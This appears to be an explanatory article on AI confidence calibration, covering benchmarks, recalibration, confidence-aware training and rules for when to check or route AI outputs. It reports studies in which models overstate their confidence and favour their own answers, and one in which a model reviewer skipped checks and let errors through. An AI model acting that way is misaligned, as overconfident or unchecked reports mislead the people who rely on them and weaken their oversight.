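The expected number of solutions in each band is the number of problems in the band times their mean stated probability. The shortfall is the expected number minus the actual number. Dividing the total shortfall by the 87 problems gives the expected calibration error (ECE), 44.66 ÷ 87 = 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every band, the ECE equals its mean stated probability minus its success rate, apart from rounding.

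The model's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. This is much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving no information and stating 50% for every problem. Stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093, but choosing that figure requires hindsight.

Although the probabilities were a poor guide to how many problems the model would solve, they were a fair guide to which ones to try first. AUROC was 0.714, slightly higher than in the invented sample of 200, where ECE was only 0.037. In about 71% of the 702 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem (9 × 78), the solved one had the higher probability. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or above, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for 17 problems could expect four solutions by choosing the ones the model rated highest, and fewer than two by choosing at random.

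The evidence for that ranking is thin because it depends on nine successes, and some of those are related; three, for example, concern the same kind of surface singularity. When the researchers resampled related problems together, on a slightly larger set of 92, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5. They also did not record how much effort went into each problem. If the model spent more effort on problems it had rated highly, its ratings would look more accurate than they were.

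The model also chose the problems itself, so nobody knows how it would have done on problems it rated below 50%. This selection probably also made the overconfidence look worse, because any list of the problems with the highest estimates will include many whose estimates are too high, just as the winning bid in an auction often comes from the bidder who overestimated most. The gap of 51 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of how overconfident the model would be on tasks someone else chose.

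### Fifteen models on 200 questions

Stated confidence looks much better in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark that tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. The others asked for precise calculations, particular words in well-known books, or facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

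Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the researchers' baseline of 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²).

The baseline is strange, however, because 25% confidence suits a guesser well. An assistant that is right about half the time is harder to predict than a guesser, because constant confidence equal to its accuracy, *r*, would score *r*(1 − *r*), which peaks at 0.25 when *r* is 50%. The last column below gives that score for the two best models and the five that failed to beat the baseline.

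| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

In this comparison, two of the five models beat the constant, two roughly matched it, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so a team cannot assume that a newer model states its confidence more accurately. Accuracy is no guide either, since the two best models had the same Brier score although one answered nearly seven more questions per hundred correctly.

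### Why the two results differ

ConfidenceBench asked how likely an answer was to be right just after the model had given it, while Khaitan and colleagues asked for a forecast of weeks of work that had not begun. In several cases in the second study, the model reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement but could not prove that statement, including one problem to which it had given a 90% chance of success. A forecaster can easily mistake a promising plan for a finished one, but there is less room for this mistake when rating a multiple-choice answer.

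The choice of questions also affects the scores. A human author wrote the ConfidenceBench questions, deliberately mixing some that most models get right with some that nobody could know the answer to. A model can score well on such a mixture largely by recognising which kind of question it is facing. An office assistant that only summarises contracts would have no such obvious differences to guide its stated confidence.

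The success rates also differed widely, and models are usually most overconfident where they do worst. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, but they were underconfident on the easiest sets. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered 97.7% of reading-comprehension questions correctly with an average confidence of 75.6%.

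To vary difficulty alone, the researchers asked models to predict a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to state the probability that the prediction would be within a given number of years. They took the true probabilities from US government life tables. When the prediction had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true probability did. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It probably occurs because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds only partly when accuracy changes.

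An exam built from hard questions will therefore make almost any model look overconfident. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) included only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly. The first models tested on it scored below 10% and had calibration errors above 80%. Those figures are out of date, and they are weak evidence of how confident the same models would have been in their answers to routine questions.

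No one has run the same model on both the conjectures and ConfidenceBench, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task, the selection or the model.

### Numbers, words, probabilities and repetition

A stated number is the easiest signal to collect, since any assistant that produces text can give one, but it is coarse. In the life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' confidence also correlated more closely with the true probability (0.94, against 0.48 for chat models). Some of that advantage may come from memory, because at least half of the responses from three of the five reasoning models showed clear signs of drawing on the life tables.

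Most users never ask for a number and instead judge confidence by the wording, such as "I think" or "this might be". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues tested how much that wording reveals in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026). They gave five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing the key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters then coded how much hedging each answer contained.

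The models did not hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is a reason to check an answer. The absence of a hedge is little reason to trust one, and hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When a question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, yet they hedged about as many of those wrong answers (27.3%) as of their wrong answers to clear questions (22.3%). A team that wants to use an assistant's confidence should therefore ask the assistant to state it as a number.

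Teams can also use token probabilities, the next-word probabilities that some APIs return. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as confidence. In another method, called P(True), the team shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the word "true". These probabilities are much finer-grained than stated numbers, but they are misleading when the model reasons before answering. Once the model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

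Studies disagree about whether token probabilities are better calibrated than stated numbers. Michael and colleagues could compare the two for three models and found stated numbers slightly better in most cases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that P(True), a token probability, had a lower ECE than stated percentages in all six chat models tested. Each model rated all four options of every question, so three-quarters of the answers it rated were wrong. Michael and colleagues measured confidence only in the model's chosen answer, which is closer to ordinary use.

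The last signal is agreement. The team asks the same question several times and uses the share of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, rates this as better calibrated than token probabilities or stated numbers, but ten responses cost ten times as much as one. The advantage may not hold for reasoning models. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), a single stated number had an AUROC of 0.713 in mathematics, while agreement between two responses had 0.705. Combining the stated numbers from eight responses raised AUROC to 0.814, though the gains were less than half as large in other sciences and in the humanities. With reasoning models, repeated sampling may be more useful for averaging stated confidence than for counting votes. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake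 that the model makes every time, such as misreading an ambiguous clause in a contract.

### Why models overstate their confidence

One explanation is the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

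Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It may not explain why their stated confidence is too high, since a test that grades only the answer gives the same score whether a model states 95% or 60%. Something else in training must push the figures up. Michael and colleagues suggest that the people who rate responses during training may prefer a confident tone.

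There is good evidence that the later stages of training make models less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE.

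The same researchers then tested whether models are biased towards their own answers. They showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence in identical answers was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with stated percentages 11 points higher.

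This suggests an easy fix, which is to paste the assistant's answer into a new message and ask for the probability that it is right. In the main experiment, this lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average, partly because three out of four answers were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence would improve calibration. On tests without listed options, the gains were generally smaller, at 6 to 18 points. On easy work where an assistant is already underconfident, the fix would probably make calibration worse.

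Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the models' internal workings. They fitted a simple formula to the activity inside small open-weight models and found that it could predict how often a model would get a question right (a correlation of 0.80 in one model). But the pattern of activity that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted stated confidence, so the information inside the model hardly influenced the number it gave. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions.

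That would be a reason to ask for confidence in a separate step. However, the ConfidenceBench models gave their answer and probability together, and the best were well calibrated. The effect may be limited to small models. A team can test both ways of asking on the same graded sample and keep whichever gives the higher AUROC. Calibration matters less for this choice because poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC.

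### Recalibrating on a local sample

Recalibration means replacing the stated confidence with the share right that the team has observed at that level. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the model, the instructions and the exact wording of the request for confidence.
2. Record the confidence for a random sample of outputs, and have people grade the outputs without seeing it.
3. Group the outputs by stated confidence, merging neighbouring levels until each group has at least 30 or so, and calculate the share right in each.
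4. Use those shares in place of the stated figures.
5. Check the new figures on graded outputs that played no part in step 3.

In the invented sample, a stated confidence of 99% becomes 97% after correction, 95% becomes 92%, and 90% becomes 80%. The last correction is the most useful because it doubles the apparent risk of error from 10% to 20%. It is also the least certain, with an interval from 63% to 90%.

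When groups are too small, fitting a curve makes better use of the data. Platt scaling, the most common choice, converts a stated confidence *c* to

σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*),

where logit(*c*) = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), σ is the function that turns a logit back into a probability, and *a* and *b* are numbers that software fits to the graded sample. For example, *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.8 would turn 99%, 95% and 90% into 98%, 90% and 80%, close to the observed shares. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a staircase that never goes down as stated confidence goes up.

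Temperature scaling is a simpler method that adjusts only *a* and omits *b*, so it cannot move a figure of 50% or more below 50%. It therefore could not correct the figures for the 87 conjectures, where every stated probability was at least 50% and the model solved about one in ten. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares the two methods on small models' stated confidence, using half the data to fit and half to test. For one model answering trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling and to 0.008 with Platt scaling.

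The choice among the better methods seems to matter less. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and simple grouping gave similar results in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026). Isotonic regression often did best in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions. Platt scaling did best in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which also rewrites the answer so that its wording matches the corrected confidence. Recalibration can also make calibration worse. In one of the four comparisons in *Wired for Overconfidence*, grouping raised ECE from 0.176 to 0.232, so step 5 is worth the extra grading.

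The study of mathematical questions found substantial improvements with only 50 graded examples, but a team whose assistant rarely errs may need several hundred. The number of errors in the sample limits what the team can learn. At an error rate of 7%, 50 outputs contain three or four errors, too few to show how the error rate varies with confidence.

Recalibration does not improve discrimination. As *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) explains, a conversion that keeps confidence figures in the same order does not change the ranking of outputs, so AUROC in the invented sample stays at 0.70. If an assistant gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, recalibration turns every figure into the average accuracy. ECE is then close to zero, but the user learns only the error rate. A very low ECE after recalibration is therefore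 no reason to rely on an assistant's confidence unless AUROC is well above 0.5.

### When the work changes

A conversion table can become inaccurate when the mix of tasks changes, even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose that of the 50 outputs given at 95% confidence, 30 were summaries, with one wrong, and 20 were calculations, with three wrong. The observed 92% accuracy averages about 97% for summaries and 85% for calculations. If calculations grow from 40% of these outputs to 90%, the expected accuracy falls to 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 85%, or about 86%.

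The team can make this correction without grading anything new, provided accuracy within each type of task has not changed. It needs fresh grades when the work includes a type of task that was missing from the sample, when the same kind of task has become harder, or when the model has been updated.

When the task or data changes, the ranking of the confidence figures often stays more accurate than the figures themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* reports that Li and Yang needed only 50 graded examples from the new task to restore most of the calibration, because the order of the figures still held. More elaborate corrections can work poorly on new data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a method that learned from token probabilities worked well on the kind of data used to fit it, but did worse than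 the uncorrected probabilities when it was fitted on one set of mathematical problems and applied to another.

Until a team has new grades, it can still use the old ranking to decide which outputs to check first, but it should not treat the old percentages as probabilities of error.

### Training models to state accurate confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence during training. One method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence *c*, and sets the reward at

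*z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. At 50%, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *c* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by finding better answers and can't profit from giving wrong ones with low confidence.

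Wang and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematical problems. They then tested it on mathematics and on general questions unlike those it was trained on. ECE is again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
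| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after a preparatory stage | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding only right answers barely improved calibration in mathematics and worsened it on general questions, which fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues about grading. RLCR more than halved the calibration error in mathematics without reducing accuracy.

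RLCR still left the model's confidence insensitive to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on one set of mathematical problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's responses before training, fewer than 5% of which had confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures that the model produces, so a model that almost never gives 30% confidence has almost no chance to learn when 30% is right.

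The preparatory stage in the last row addresses this with examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times. They set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of attempts that were right and that response's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the right responses got a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The researchers then balanced the examples so that low targets appeared as often as high ones.

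Even with this training, the improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar work. On general questions, ECE was 0.182, about twice the figure for mathematics, and AUROC was 0.713, no better than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's on the conjectures. A team still has to compare a model's stated confidence with graded outputs from the team's own work, even if the developer advertises such training.

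## Deciding when to accept, check or do the work yourself

Once a team knows how often a kind of output is wrong, it can work out whether checking is worth the trouble. The answer depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the probability that the output is wrong
- *d*, the catch rate, or share of errors that the check stops
- *L*, the loss if a wrong output gets through
- *c*, the cost of the check, in the same units as the loss

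Accepting an output unchecked costs *p* × *L* on average. Checking it costs *c* every time, and some errors still get through, so the average cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong output costs 500, a check costs 10 and the check catches 80% of errors. Checking then lowers the expected cost when *p*, the probability that the output is wrong, is above 10 ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%.

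*Removable Defects* (2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1957 and 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide. The threshold for checking has to fall as the possible loss rises. If the loss is 5,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.25%, but if the loss is 50, the chance has to be above 25%. A single policy such as "check anything below 90% confidence" cannot suit both cases.

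### What it costs to believe a stated 99%

Now take an assistant that states 99% confidence on a type of task but is right only 92% of the time.

| Chance of error used | Cost of accepting | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as stated | 5 | 11 |
| 8%, as observed | 40 | 18 |

A user who believes the stated figure accepts the output and loses 40 on average, compared with 18 for checking. The rule therefore needs a recalibrated probability. Overconfidence does not always change the decision, though. If the assistant were right 98% of the time, its error rate would be twice what it stated, but accepting would still lose less on average.

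*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced this mistake with an AI as the reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures would save time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes). The actual rate was 30%. When the model was given this rate, no errors got through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the times in the instructions, skipping look-ups saved 21 minutes a brief, but the resulting errors lost 135.

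A warning to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the figure unverified but checked nothing. People may respond differently, since the reviewer was a single model doing the arithmetic in its instructions.

### How thorough the check should be

A check can miss important errors, though teams often assume it catches nearly everything. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who reviewed the step-by-step log of an AI agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects. If a check catches only 40% of errors, the threshold in the example doubles to 5%. The errors are just as harmful, so the team should look for a better check before accepting more work unchecked.

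*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives when a better check is worth its extra cost for AI agents that pass work to one another. The extra cost must be no more than the loss from a missed error, times the probability of a catchable error, times the extra share of errors caught. Suppose a missed error costs 500, and adding a second reader raises the cost of a check from 10 to 25 and its catch rate from 80% to 95%. The second reader reduces the total cost only if more than 20% of outputs are wrong (15 ÷ (0.15 × 500)).

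In Lijo's model, the user can check for any length of time. The model assumes that each further minute has the same chance of revealing a remaining error. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes and missing it loses 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 0.85%. At an error rate of 8%, the best checking time is about 11 minutes.

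In this model, a reviewer who spends the optimal amount of time checking lets through errors in 0.85% of outputs, whatever the assistant's error rate. A better assistant therefore saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until it is good enough to need no checking. Underestimating the error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. At high error rates, a reviewer who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per task overall, while one who thinks it is ten times its true value loses about 7. These figures depend on the assumption about detection, but they are a reason to err on the side of checking.

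### When to do the work yourself

Doing the work without the assistant costs the person's time plus the expected loss from their own errors. If the work takes 30 and the person is wrong 3% of the time, the total is 30 + 0.03 × 500 = 45. In the main example, checking costs 10 + 100*p*, which reaches 45 when *p* is 35%. The user should therefore accept below 2.5%, check between 2.5% and 35%, and do the work themselves above that. (This treats the cost of fixing a caught error as part of the check. If fixing is expensive, both thresholds change.)

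When checking takes almost as long as doing the work, the middle range, where checking is the best choice, can disappear. If a check costs 40, checking is never the cheapest choice, so the user should accept the output when the chance of error is below 9% and do the work themselves when it is higher. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, similarly distinguishes extracting fields from documents, where reviewing every output is still worthwhile, from work that is mostly judgement, where it is not.

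Checking also limits how much time an assistant can save. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, where an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review the result. If experts review every output, even an instant and perfect assistant cannot make the work more than 3.7 times as fast.

### Actions that cannot be undone

When an assistant proposes to delete a database or send a payment, it may be impossible to repair the damage if the action is wrong. Estimates of the loss often assume that someone can repair it later. When no one can, the loss is much larger, and not acting becomes an option worth evaluating.

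*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which analyses AI agents that act on stored information, proves that an imperfect check is worth making only when the consequences of an error fall in a middle range. Below that range, the agent may as well act without checking. Above it, the risk that remains after a successful check still outweighs the cost of not acting. Suppose an action is wrong 8% of the time, not acting costs 300, and a check costs 10 and catches 80% of errors. The middle range then runs from a loss of about 160 to one of about 18,000. If a wrong action costs 50,000, acting unchecked costs 4,000 on average. Checking first reduces this to 810, which is still worse than not acting.

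A team can respond by improving the check or making the action reversible. A check that cost 100 and caught 99% of errors would bring the total to 140. If a backup costs 20 and reduces the loss from 50,000 to 500, the backup and the ordinary check together cost 38.

### When there is too little time to check everything

Reviewers who cannot check everything the rule recommends should start where each minute of checking prevents the most loss. They should rank outputs by *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c*, which can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of error. Suppose two outputs would each cost 500 if wrong. The first has a 20% chance of error, but a 10-minute check would catch only 30% of errors, so each minute prevents a loss of 3 on average. The second has an 8% chance of error, and a 5-minute check would catch 90% of errors, so each minute prevents a loss of 7.2 on average. The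 reviewer should check the second output first.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. They scored each answer by multiplying its risk of error by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the error mattered. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by this score. But about 102 of the errors selected by the score could be corrected from the source material, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

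The researchers created the errors and set the ease-of-correction scores themselves, and no human reviewers took part. They gave no credit for spotting an error without correcting it, although a reviewer who can't fix an answer can still withhold it. The value ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed because many of them were hard to correct. A team that can withhold answers should therefore give ease of correction less weight.

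Some review time should still go to a random sample, since checking only suspicious outputs gives a misleading error rate. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, 2026) proposes dividing that effort among tasks by their importance, difficulty and cost of grading. In two comparisons, this method needed up to 22.7% and 4.5% fewer human labels than an equal split to reach the same precision.

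### The curve of error against acceptance

A team can see how much a confidence signal helps by accepting the most confident outputs first and recording the error rate as it accepts more. Researchers call the result a risk–coverage curve. The invented sample of 200 outputs from the previous section gives three points on this curve.

| Accept outputs stated at | Share accepted | Errors accepted | Error rate of all accepted | Error rate of the group just added |
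|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 4 of 120 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 95% or more | 85% | 8 of 170 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 90% or more | 100% | 14 of 200 | 7.0% | 20.0% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate among accepted outputs would be about 7% no matter how many the team accepted. If every correct output had higher confidence than every wrong one, the error rate would stay at zero until the team had accepted 93% of the outputs.

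The last column is the one to use when choosing a point on the curve, because it gives the error rate of the group the team is about to add, and the checking rule applies to that group. Suppose the loss from accepting a wrong output is 250, so checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 5%. Outputs stated at 95% or more have an overall error rate of 4.7%, but those stated at exactly 95% are wrong 8% of the time. Accepting one of those costs 20 on average, and checking it costs 14.

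With the original loss of 500, the threshold is 2.5%, and the team should check even the outputs with a stated confidence of 99%. That conclusion is uncertain because the interval for those outputs' error rate, 1.3% to 8.3%, includes the threshold.

### Routing by kind of case

Routing means deciding in advance who handles each kind of case. The team grades the assistant and the person on the same kinds of case and gives each kind to whichever is more accurate. The table reuses the assistant's earlier error rates, but the person's figures are invented.

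| Task | Share of work | Assistant right | Person right | Give to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50% | 97% | 94% | Assistant |
| Look-ups | 30% | 95% | 90% | Assistant |
| Calculations | 20% | 80% | 96% | Person |
| All | 100% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 96.2% when routed |

The person and the assistant are almost equally accurate overall, but routing each kind of case to whichever is better at it removes more than 40% of the errors either would make alone. Routing requires a reliable way to recognise the kind of case, but no judgement about individual answers. It also requires a real difference in accuracy between the two. The assistant's 5% error rate on look-ups comes from only 60 outputs, and its interval extends to 13.7%, so the person may be better at them. Where the person's time is expensive or some errors cost more than others, the team should compare total costs instead of accuracy.

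Teams can also use the assistant's confidence to decide who handles each case. For an experiment, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, chose 20 cases. The AI was right on 90% of the 10 where it was more confident and 60% of the other 10. Someone who could get more than 60% of the less confident cases right would improve the overall result by doing those cases themselves.

### How well people judge their own answers

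When the person and the assistant disagree on a case, the person also has to judge how likely their own answer is to be right. Ma and colleagues ran three experiments on whether correcting people's self-confidence improves their reliance on AI. Participants read a short profile of someone, with details such as age, occupation and education, and predicted whether that individual earned more than $50,000 a year.

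In the first experiment, 94 people gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. People whose confidence was less well calibrated showed more underreliance on the AI (a correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34).

The second experiment had 241 people work without AI and tested three ways to improve their calibration. One group had to explain why their answers might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, and a third practised on 20 cases with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. Explaining and feedback improved calibration, but betting did not. People found explaining more demanding, so the third experiment used feedback.

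In that experiment, 117 participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and about half of them received the feedback training first. Trained participants rejected less of the AI's correct advice and gave more accurate final answers, but they did not accept significantly less of its wrong advice. They tended to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and led to more errors when it was not.

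The gain in accuracy may have had little to do with reliance. Trained participants got 78% right before they saw any advice, which was already better than the AI. Their final answers were not significantly more accurate. They had also practised on 20 more cases than the comparison group, with the correct answers shown.

*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a first study in which 90.6% of 128 people doing a similar task were overconfident. In the second study, 159 people received feedback on their calibration and then did 20 more cases with or without AI. Those without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated, while those with AI improved largely because they copied its answers and confidence. A short training session therefore seems a poor substitute for a graded record of the person's own work.

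### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether a person working with an AI usually outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

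| Combination compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 |
| Better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| Better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 (not clearly above zero) |

In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was more accurate alone, the person or the AI. In one set of experiments, people scored 55% alone on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

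In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, too few to test that approach. The review also covers older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The shortfall persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Combinations did better where people and AI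 handled different parts of the task, which supports routing, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

The design of the experiments may explain part of the shortfall. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found only 10 in which participants were told whether answers were right. Participants in the other studies had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Results tended to be better in the studies that gave feedback, though none compared feedback with no feedback.

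Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. Dialogue raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama alone scored 39% and people alone scored 55.5%. People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone.

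Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and co-authors, in which people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. Those participants achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they could have gained by always choosing the better answer. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone.

### Two sources of loss

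Someone can fall short of the best possible result by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person's score with three others:

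- **The baseline** is the score from always using the AI or always using the person, whichever is better.
- **The benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and chooses between them as well as the available information allows.
- **The constrained benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real person did.

The gap between the two benchmarks is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's score is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

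Take the earlier user who got 72 of 100 yes-or-no questions right alone, and 79 with advice from an assistant that got 80 right. The two disagreed on 32 questions, and the assistant was right on 20 of those. The baseline is 80. An ideal chooser would get 92, since both were wrong on the other 8. The user followed the assistant in only 13 disagreements, and the best possible score at that rate is 85. The user therefore lost 7 answers by following the assistant too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 12, so that they can compare experiments.)

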